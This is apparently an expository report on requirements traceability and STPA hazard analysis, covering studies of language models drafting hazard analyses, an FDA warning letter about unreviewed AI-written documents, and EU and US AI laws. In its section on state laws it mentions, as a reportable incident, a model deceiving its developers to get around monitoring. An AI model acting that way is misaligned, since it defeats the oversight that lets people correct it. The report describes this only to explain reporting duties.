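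After a change, rechecking everything is safe but takes a lot of work. Rempel describes a problem called the "Big Freeze", in which certifying a product takes so much effort that its makers avoid changing it afterwards. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) presents a way to recheck less of an assurance case for automated driving. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim such as acceptable safety. When a requirement changes, a program finds the part of the argument that depends on it and reruns the checks that use it directly. Checks further up the argument need rerunning only if the results below them have changed.

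A measured rate nearly always changes a little when it is measured again. If the retrained model detects 91 of 100 cases instead of 90, R-1 is still "not yet established" and nothing above it needs to be reviewed again. The hospital should therefore compare the requirement's status, using a margin fixed in advance, and keep the exact number for the record. The procedure also follows only recorded dependencies. If the link between the monitors and R-1 is missing, the program will skip R-1 and report no problems.

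Suspect links should also lower any overall score, but whether they do depends on how the tool counts them. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Trustable Compliance Report*, an unreviewed item scores zero, and an item with a suspect link adds zero to the score of the item above it. The documentation of score-json, a software project that uses the framework, describes the calculation as using only the items without suspect links. Suppose a statement's score is the average of two supporting items, which score 0.9 and 0.5, and the second becomes suspect. Counting the suspect item as zero lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.45. Leaving it out raises the average to 0.9, so doubt about part of the argument would make the system look safer. A team should check which calculation its tool uses before sharing the score.

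### Whether maintained links repay the effort

The best evidence that trace links help comes from a controlled experiment. Mäder and Egyed (2016), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people maintenance tasks on two existing programs. The participants had trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so the results would depend more on understanding the problem than on programming skill.

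Antony gives the details in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article for a company that sells traceability tools. The programs were GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, which manages medical records. Participants completed eight different tasks a total of 461 times. They took an average of 889 seconds per task without links and 678 seconds with them, which is 24% less, and the share of correct solutions rose from 50% to 74%. In an earlier paper, *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (2012), Mäder and Egyed reported similar effects with 52 participants, who were 21% faster with links and produced 60% more correct solutions.

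These effects are large, and the gain in correctness is the one that matters for safety. But the links in the experiment led to source code, whereas most of the hospital's links lead from requirements up to hazards and losses. The participants also received the links ready-made. The experiment compared links with no links, so it can't show how people perform with outdated links. Schlathölter argues that stale links do active harm by misleading developers, which is plausible, since a developer who trusts a wrong link may look no further. Some participants found bare links confusing and asked for comments on them, which is a good argument for the rationale field.

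In a follow-up study of medium to large open-source projects, Rempel and Mäder measured how far each component's existing links would support a particular development activity, and compared this with the number of defects in the component. Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, reports a significant effect of traceability on the defect rate but doesn't give its size. "Effect" is a strong word here, because careful developers probably keep better links and also make fewer mistakes, which may explain part of the result. The earlier experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided which tasks came with links, and the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

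The costs are less well measured. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020. It identified easier change management as the main benefit and the work of creating and maintaining links as the main drawback, and called for stronger evidence from industry. Schlathölter cites a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to adopting traceability. Mäder and Egyed's 2012 paper compared the time saved only with the initial cost of setting up the links.

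A rough calculation shows why people hesitate. If the system with 400 links needs five minutes of work per link, the total is about 33 hours. If each maintenance task then takes 211 seconds less, as in the experiment, the team has to complete about 570 tasks to recover that time, and more if it checks the links again later. In a small project, the time saved will rarely justify the links on its own, but avoided mistakes might, if one of them would have left the alert threshold too high for a month.

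A link also usually helps an auditor, or a colleague two years later, rather than the person who writes it. Teams therefore tend to put the work off until someone demands the records, and the results are poor. Rempel cites an analysis of trace records that medical-device makers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All the submissions attempted to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links, and links too coarse or too fine for a reader to understand the reason for them.

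The hospital can save work by recording each link when it makes the decision, while the people involved still remember the reason. Language models can suggest links that people have overlooked, but someone has to confirm them. The hospital can tie the rest of the upkeep to its own events. For example, the committee could refuse to consider an update while any link to R-1, R-2 or R-3 is still suspect.

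## Using language models to draft and link the analysis

A large language model can draft in minutes the hundreds of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that take analysts weeks to write. The drafts often look finished, but the chain from requirements to losses is supposed to record people's reasons, and a drafted item may not have any behind it.

### Which steps go to the language model

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the first two steps of STPA to people, who list the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A language model then drafts the UCAs. An engineer dismisses the wrong ones and adds others, and the model drafts loss scenarios from the corrected list for another review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses one language model to draft scenarios for each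 UCA and another to group them into recurring types, and treats the results as candidates, not a complete list.

In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Martins, da Silva and colleagues also use a language model for part of the first step. They trained a small model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents describing how a planned system will operate. About 80% of the items it extracted were right, and it found about 81% of those it should have found. However, AI wrote 99 of the 134 training documents.

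A more basic objection to drafting losses this way is that losses should come from stakeholders, and a design document contains only what its authors thought of. A description of the hospital's sepsis model would not mention parents' fear of being excluded from decisions about their child. People should therefore keep control of the losses, the system boundary and the trade-offs between hazards. Language models are better suited to drafting UCAs and scenarios, because that work is repetitive and the control structure limits what can be relevant.

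### A test on aircraft brakes

In early 2025, Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, on the handbook's aircraft-brake example. They gave it a picture of the control structure, eight losses, eight hazards and some sample entries, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA then sorted the results.

| Drafted items | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
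|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for the scenarios is hard to believe. The eight hazards for the aircraft's brakes included some that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 pointed to hazards of this kind, and the annotators accepted all 22, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection".

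Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply, correctly, that a scenario may lead to a hazard without involving a UCA. But the hazard still has to belong to the system, and their own definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that doesn't pertain to the system. Without the 22 scenarios, the number of good ones falls from 49 to 27, or 54%. This count may be a little harsh, since one of the borrowed hazards, a vehicle too close to terrain or obstacles, could apply to an aircraft.

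The first five scenarios in the paper also include an autopilot malfunction and a structural failure of the wing. The annotators marked down only one of the 50 scenarios, so at least four of these five must have passed. All five give a single fault as the cause, which Leveson and Thomas warn against, and none explains why the brake controller would do the wrong thing.

The UCAs were better, probably because each had to name a control action from the diagram. But one of the first five, that the brake unit does not engage automatic braking "when required", was linked to aircraft flying too close together. "When required" does not specify a context, and wheel brakes do not affect the distance between aircraft in flight. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook during training.

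### Drafted links and justified links

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the hazard and loss should be linked in each of 75 pairs from five systems in the handbook. It proposed all of the handbook's links for every system (100% recall). Its precision, the share of its proposed links that were also in the handbook, ranged from 50% to 100% across the systems.

Precision was lowest for a radiation therapy machine, where only four of the eight proposed links were in the handbook. Some of the other four, though counted as errors, turned out to be valid links missing from the handbook, so a language model can evidently find links that experts overlook. For example, the handbook did not link the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient.

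The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks. For the military aviation example, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o approved all 21 pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done just as well.

Such a "yes" is a *drafted link*, a suggestion that two items belong together. It becomes a *justified link* when a named person accepts it and records a reason that others can check. Suppose a language model proposes linking H-2 (needless tests or drugs) to L-3 (the physician's reputation), a link that is not in the hospital's table. No reference list can settle whether the link is right, so somebody has to ask the ward's physicians. The language model could also draft a fluent reason for the link, but a person would still have to check and accept that reason.

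Attaching evidence to a model's output can give reviewers something to check. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a program that bases its scenarios on reports from NASA's aviation incident database. Its developers measured realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar real report. That measure favours scenarios that resemble past incidents, but a hazard analysis should also find dangers nobody has reported yet.

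### Applying STPA to the drafting tool

A drafting tool can cause harm, for example by inventing a safety standard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built such a tool and then applied STPA to it. The dangers they found include an unlogged request to the language model, an unnoticed change of model between runs, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. They wrote eight principles for governing the tool itself and 21 for the analyses it writes.

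The tool creates a slot for every combination of control action and the four UCA types, so the language model cannot choose which UCAs to consider. The model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. The tool then creates a slot for a constraint for each UCA. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, show why this helps. When they asked four language models to describe every safety concern in a technical patent, the average answer covered about four cases. When a program went through the combinations of components and unsafe actions, the average was about 111, though many combinations may be of no practical importance.

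Chen and Fleming also tested how well language models find the components. One query found 66% of them on average, and four queries combined found 92%. But precision fell from 57% to 17%, partly because the same sensor appeared under several names. Checking each candidate against the document raised precision to 74% and lowered recall to 81%.

Slots guarantee only that the table is full and every link is present, so 100% coverage is not evidence of quality. A controller missing from the control structure gets no slots, so the hospital would still have overlooked its records administrator. A language model may also fill a slot that should stay empty. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots with UCAs, although the fourth type applies only to actions that have a duration. In another test, the tool recorded eight cut-off replies as "not applicable". An auditor needs to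 be able to tell such a failure from a deliberate decision that a slot doesn't apply.

For each run, the tool writes a *run manifest*, a file that lists the model, its settings, the tool's version, and hashes of the system description and the principles. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if the text changes. A separate log records the time and step of every call to the language model, with hashes of the prompt and the reply. By default, the tool doesn't store the texts themselves, which protects confidential details. An investigator can use a hash to verify a saved text but not to recover a missing one, so the hospital should keep the full texts in restricted storage.

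An *export gate* runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording or missing links. If they find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until an engineer fixes the problem or gives a written reason for overriding the gate. This prevents careless exports, but an engineer determined to get around the gate can always open the working files.

### What the tool's scores mean

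Tetteh and colleagues asked whether language models would reach the same principles by analysing the tool. Together, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight machinery principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 of the writing principles and three of the machinery principles. The researchers conclude that the principles follow from the tool's design and that a capable enough model will find them.

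The prompt contained all 29 principles, and most of the eight were worded as instructions to the language model to write an unsafe control action on the subject, so "recovered" is a generous word. Another run provides better evidence, because the weaker pair received no principles and still covered six of the eight.

That run was part of an attempt to repeat an exploratory test in which coverage of the eight principles had seemed to rise with stronger sets of instructions and to become complete only with the full set. With fixed settings, the pattern disappeared, and the weaker pair covered six principles without instructions and three with the full set. Tetteh and colleagues report this and no longer treat coverage as a measure of how well the instructions work.

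The scoring method is crude, because a program counts a principle as covered if certain word patterns appear in the analysis. It counted the export-gate principle as covered in an analysis of a car's emergency brakes because the text mentioned failures that "were reported" before a "release". Longer texts also give the program more to match. The weaker pair covered four of the eight principles with a 66-word description of the tool and all eight with a 490-word description of the same components. Another language model that judged the analyses agreed only moderately with the program (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

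A separate experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and skipped UCA types. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean safety score rose from 1.03 without instructions to 1.85 with the 21 writing principles, but only to 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest. Specific instructions do change what the model writes. However, the researchers devised the scoring rules themselves, no practising safety engineers have independently scored the answers, and a carefully worded analysis can still miss the main hazard.

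One of the 21 principles may create a problem because it requires every constraint to include a measurable condition. In the tool's analysis of itself, all 156 constraints had one, but 38 cited no source. A language model that has to supply a number will do so even if it has no source for it. If a model had drafted R-1, the "90%" would look the same as a figure that the hospital's committee had debated.

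### Newer models and harder judgements

Earlier studies were mostly less favourable than the brake test. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that Diemert and Weber found something useful in 64% of responses in 2023, and that Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that about half of ChatGPT's UCAs needed correction. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that under half of the responses in Diemert and Weber's study were correct, and that Qi and colleagues found results unreliable without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA alone.

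The largest recent test uses a different method, the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers perform under the standard ISO 26262. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial cases in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. They tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. The models had to describe the dangerous event and then rate its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level.

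The language models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk. They were much worse at describing how the event unfolds, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues blame missing context. In their example, the experts describe a car accelerating downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the language model puts it on a straight urban road and leaves out the distance. The scenario as printed gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information. Losing such details from the context of a UCA would be just as serious.

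For the safety level, the best score was 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones and has a maximum of 1. A program with a few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The most dangerous mistake was to rate a case as needing no safety level when the experts had assigned one. The language models made this mistake in 15% of the cases with an assigned level, and in 41% when asked to write out their reasoning.

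These results fit the earlier view of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who thought language models were suited to suggesting what could go wrong, since an engineer can discard a bad suggestion, but doubted that they could judge severity or controllability. Stronger models have since appeared, so the hospital should test a current one on cases its own staff have already analyzed.

### Why the analysts should go first

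Siddique argues that reading a draft is a poor way to find what it omits. Reviewers tend to adopt the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking what is there, and doubt any danger that only they have noticed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

In Siddique's formulas, a person working alone finds 85% of the dangers, a person reviewing a language model's draft finds 68%, and a person who works first and then asks the language model for gaps finds 90%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The calculation also gives the reviewer only 60% of the normal time, while the person who works first gets the full time. If both get 60%, the same formulas give 68% for the reviewer and 67% for the person who works first, so working first helps only if the analysts keep their full time.

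*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for using a language model as a second checker. If a person finds 80% of the hazards and a language model finds 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), assuming their misses are independent. If the model misses everything the person misses, the pair still misses 20%. Analysts are more likely to catch hazards the model misses if they finish their own list before seeing its draft.

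### AI-written specifications in an FDA inspection

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter that the FDA sent to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs on 2 April 2026. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, but did not object to the use of AI itself.

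The company had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. A careful reviewer could have found errors in the documents, but would have needed to know the regulations or compare the drafts with them to notice this omission. If the company resumes production with the help of AI, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the AI's output.

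According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Besides the unreviewed documents, inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes.

### A review procedure for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to draft scenarios for its 16 UCAs, which could mean 64 drafts. The analysts should first write their own scenarios for a few UCAs, including UCA-1, and date them. Comparing these with the model's drafts will show which scenarios are missing from each set.

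Reviewers can read all 64 drafts. In a system with 320, they should read every draft that could lead to death or injury and every "not applicable", and take a random sample of the rest. If 60 randomly chosen drafts contain no errors, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. That could still leave 16 bad drafts in 320, so sampling isn't enough for the most serious losses. Because the annotators in the brake test accepted a satellite, it is also worth planting a few absurd drafts to see if the reviewers notice.

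Reviewers should reject or rewrite a draft if it has any of these faults:

- The hazard belongs to another system.
- The context is empty, as in "when required".
- The scenario names a broken part and explains nothing else.
- A number or standard has no source that the reviewer has opened.
- "Not applicable" comes without a reason.

Each draft also needs a provenance record, in addition to the usual trace record. Here is an invented one for a scenario behind UCA-1:

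| Field | Entry for draft D-12 |
|---|---|
| Drafted by | Name, version and settings of the language model |
| Input | Full prompt; version 3 of the control structure |
| Original text | The sepsis model sends no alert because a sensor fails |
| Source offered | None |
| Reviewer and date | A nurse on the ward; 20 February |
| Decision | Accepted after rewriting |
| Final text | A loose lead makes an infant's heart rate look steady, the software does not check for loose leads, and the sepsis model sends no alert |
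| Reason | Two incident reports describe loose leads that nobody noticed |

The original text shows how much the nurse contributed. If hundreds of drafts pass unchanged within an hour, an auditor can reasonably conclude that nobody read them. A draft should keep its temporary number and stay out of the coverage figures until someone accepts it. The hospital should also keep rejected drafts, because if an infant is later harmed in a way that one of them described, investigators will want to know who rejected it and why.

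## What laws and standards require to be traceable

The hospital has so far kept its trace records by choice, but laws and engineering standards require some such records. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois require certain AI developers to document how they assess and reduce risks. None of their laws mentions STPA or any other method of hazard analysis. The older standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices also mostly leave the method open, but their requirements for trace links are much stricter.

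### High-risk systems in the EU

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

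The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A company that sold the sepsis model as a medical device would probably have until August 2028. The details may still change, because the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people equally well and can replace some of the Act's duties.

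Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that relies on the exemption needs a good record of changes to show that the design has not changed significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model on data from new patients counts as a significant change, though retraining is likely to be the most common change to AI systems.

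Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the AI system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. An STPA chain could supply most of this. The date in R-1's trace record would help show that the hospital set its target in advance.

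The chain covers more than Article 9 in two ways. Article 9 covers risks to health and fundamental rights, which include L-1 (death or injury) and L-4 (privacy), but not staff time or a physician's reputation (L-2 and L-3). It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. If clinicians order tests hours after an alert (UCA-9) because the ward has too few nurses, the provider may be entitled to leave that delay out of its file, but the hospital still has to deal with it.

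Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, any trade-offs, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and later changes to the system. These items correspond closely to the fields of a good trace record.

Annex IV's weak point is that it does not require the provider to connect particular risks to particular design choices and tests, so a provider could submit good documents on all three that nobody can relate to each other. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act, and an assessor could object if it is hard to follow. But a table listing the Act's articles beside file names might be enough, and a reader could not learn from it what protects an infant with sepsis. Smaller companies may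 use a simplified form, which assessors have to accept.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For other systems, loss scenarios are a good way to choose what to record. For UCA-1, a missing alert, the software would have to record the risk scores below the threshold, along with the threshold and model version in use at the time. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a hospital, since an infection's effects on an infant's development can take years to appear.

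Providers that follow *harmonised standards*, which are official technical standards, are legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so a provider preparing an Article 9 file has to decide for itself how much detail is enough.

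### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which could cause very large-scale harm.

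Developers that sign this chapter identify such risks, including loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons. They write scenarios for each risk, model how it could happen, decide whether it is acceptable, and explain all this in a report to the EU's AI Office. They also keep a record of their key decisions. The scenarios and recorded decisions are closest to an STPA chain. The Code calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but developers can choose the method, so an STPA such as the one in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* could be part of that modelling.

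The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament points out that the Code does not provide the same presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three US states regulate *frontier* models, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A sepsis model based on linear regression takes far fewer. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

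California's SB 53 came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarizes it as requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and publish transparency reports. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same structure and, according to the New York State Legislature, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027 and to have a framework from 1 January 2028.

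New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. California also uses "approaches", as Plural Policy's digest of the bill shows. This difference could affect the records, because a developer can describe an approach in general terms but would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles a topic without mentioning actual procedures.

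The laws of all three states already specify the losses. They define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

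This gives a compliance chain only two losses at the top. A model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition, because there would be no single incident and the advice would fit none of the three routes. The laws are deliberately limited to catastrophes, so a developer that builds its chain only to comply will have no requirements against most of the harm its products could do. An auditor should take this into account when interpreting the result.

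The laws require a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification is much like the rationale field in a trace record, but it covers the whole framework rather than each link. Developers that black out parts of a published document must keep the original information for five years.

They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Some of these incidents need not involve harm. For example, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In STPA's terms, they must report a hazard even if no loss has followed.

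Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and reports and explains any material departure from the law's requirements, including the reason for it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk-assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which New York does not.

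Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, which slightly overstates it. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework but lets the developer decide how much to promise on each. A developer that promised little and kept its promises could therefore get a clean report. To prepare for the audit, a developer needs to link each promise to evidence, but not to the losses. Without links to the losses, nobody can tell whether it promised enough.

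### Engineering standards that already demand links

In other industries, a developer has to show the links themselves. DO-178C, published in 2011, is a standard for aircraft software that aviation regulators accept as a way to show compliance. It requires more evidence when a software failure could be worse for the aircraft. For the most critical software, developers trace system requirements to software requirements, then to more detailed requirements, and then to source code. They also trace requirements to test cases, and test cases to results. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can find code that has no corresponding requirement.

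The standard has a useful rule for *derived requirements*, which specify behaviour that is not in the higher-level requirements. Developers must explain why each one exists and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole aircraft. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown rule may well have been a derived requirement, and sending it to someone who knew the sensors would have been an easy precaution.

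Machine learning fits this scheme badly because nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line. Developers can still trace a requirement to the training data, the training procedure and the tests, but a reviewer can't use those links to find behaviour that nobody asked for.

For cars, ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis that looks for dangerous malfunctions. Each dangerous event leads to a *safety goal*, comparable to a safety constraint in STPA, which engineers break down into requirements for the vehicle's systems, hardware and software. Every safety requirement must be traceable to its source, to any requirements derived from it, and to its verification. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, such as a perception model misjudging an unusual scene, and includes STPA among its examples. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends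 both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before it is ready to adopt a full standard. It calls for safety requirements for the AI system and its data, and for an argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets them.

ISO 14971 covers medical devices and is the closest match for the sepsis model. It requires the manufacturer to keep a risk management file that traces each hazard to its analysis, the evaluation of its risk, the measures against it, the proof that those measures work, and the evaluation of any remaining risk. The manufacturer can choose its own method of analysis. The hospital's chain would supply most of the file, but its vocabulary would need translating. ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a *hazardous situation* as one in which people are exposed to a hazard. H-1, an infant with developing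 sepsis who stays untested, is closer to a hazardous situation, so listing it as a hazard would confuse a medical-device assessor.

Only SAE's recommended practice J3187 is about STPA itself. SAE, a professional body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, first published it in 2022. It explains how to apply STPA to safety-critical systems. It is voluntary, so a company has to follow it only if a contract or customer requires it.

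### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Who keeps the record | From when | What they record | Part of the chain that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Risks, measures, tests against preset thresholds | Hazards to requirements, with test results |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Same dates | Design choices, assumptions, signed tests, changes | Trace records, especially rationale and version |
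| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider builds in logging; provider and deployer keep logs | Same dates | Events that reveal risks | Loss scenarios, to choose what to log |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Published July 2025; the Act's own rules apply from August 2025 | Risk scenarios, acceptance decisions, model reports | Losses, hazards, loss scenarios |
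| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | Hazards, requirements, reasons for changes |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Same, with more detail on procedures | Same, with named controllers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers; auditor writes the audit report | 2027 (disclosure statement); 2028 (framework and audit) | Same, plus annual audit report | Links from each promise to evidence |
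| DO-178C | Aircraft software developer | 2011 edition | Links between requirements, code and tests | Requirements to results |
| ISO 26262 | Carmaker and suppliers | 2018 edition | Links from hazards to requirements and verification | Hazards to results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Carmaker and AI suppliers | 2024 edition | AI and data requirements; safety argument | Loss scenarios, requirements, evidence |
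| ISO 14971 | Device manufacturer | 2019 edition | Links from each hazard to controls and remaining risk | Whole chain, after translating terms |
| SAE J3187 | Anyone who adopts it | First published 2022 | The STPA itself | Losses to loss scenarios |

The engineering standards have edition dates because they become binding only through a regulator, a law or a contract.

STPA could still enter the state laws indirectly. All three require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. J3187 is currently one of many voluntary practices, but if enough frontier developers adopted it, a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why.

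### Whether to prescribe a method

The case for a prescribed method is that regulators could compare one company's records with another's. The New York State Legislature found that developers were not all providing consistent and sufficient information, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". If one developer lists eight hazards from an STPA and another lists 200 failure modes, nobody can tell from the numbers which was more careful. With a common method, auditors could learn one format and software could check for missing links. A company would also find it harder to pick whichever method makes its product look safest.

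The usual objection to such requirements is that people learn to fill in the form. The poor trace records that medical-device makers sent to the FDA give this objection some support. If STPA were required, people could likewise fill in every cell of the table without much thought.

Others worry that it is too early for a law to name STPA. The published STPAs of AI are mostly case studies by researchers, and the law would be hard to change if another method turned out to find more hazards. The EU tied its high-risk rules to standards that did not exist yet, and it gave the delay in writing those standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The amendment that postponed them also replaced a planned mandatory template for monitoring systems after sale with a voluntary one, due by September 2027, so that providers can adapt the monitoring to their own organisation.

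California had already chosen a lighter approach. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency for safety and accountability. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak framework, but it helps less if each company uses its own categories, because critics have to work out what each document covers before they can say what is missing.

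Requiring a particular method would also not be enough to make records comparable. Two teams could both follow STPA on the same sepsis model and produce very different records, because STPA lets the analysts choose the losses and the system boundary. A regulator that wanted comparable records would achieve more by specifying the losses and the boundary for each type of product than by naming the method.

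ISO 14971 suggests a reasonable compromise: requiring the links but letting the company choose its method of analysis. An AI law could require a developer to show, for every serious risk it identified, where the risk came from, what the developer did about it, who accepted the remaining risk, and which test supports that decision. Either STPA or a well-kept fault tree would satisfy such a rule. Companies could still document the links poorly, but an assessor could pick any risk and ask for its test. Current AI laws do not clearly oblige a developer to be able to provide one.

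## Auditing a developer through the chain

An auditor who may ask for the test of any risk still has to decide which risks to pick and what counts as a good answer. The procedure here has six steps. The auditor sets the scope, tests the list of losses, traces a sample of items up and down the chain, inspects the evidence, interviews the people listed in the chain as controllers, and classifies the findings. The hospital audit below is invented, as is most of the hospital's chain.

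### Scope, losses and sample

The easiest way to get a clean report is to narrow the audit's scope. If the hospital asked the auditor to check only the model, the audit would miss the 12 UCAs that belong to people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of the companies that build the most capable models should cover the whole company, including the AI it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

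The scope should also name a version and a date. On that date, the auditor copies the records before telling the hospital which items the audit will examine. Otherwise someone could tidy up only those items.

Next, the auditor looks for people the analysts did not consult and asks them what outcomes they would refuse to accept. At the hospital, these people are parents, because its list of losses doesn't include parents being shut out of decisions about their own child. The auditor has no authority to add this loss, but can report the omission if there is no record of whether anyone raised it. The auditor does this before the tracing because every later step takes the list of losses as given.

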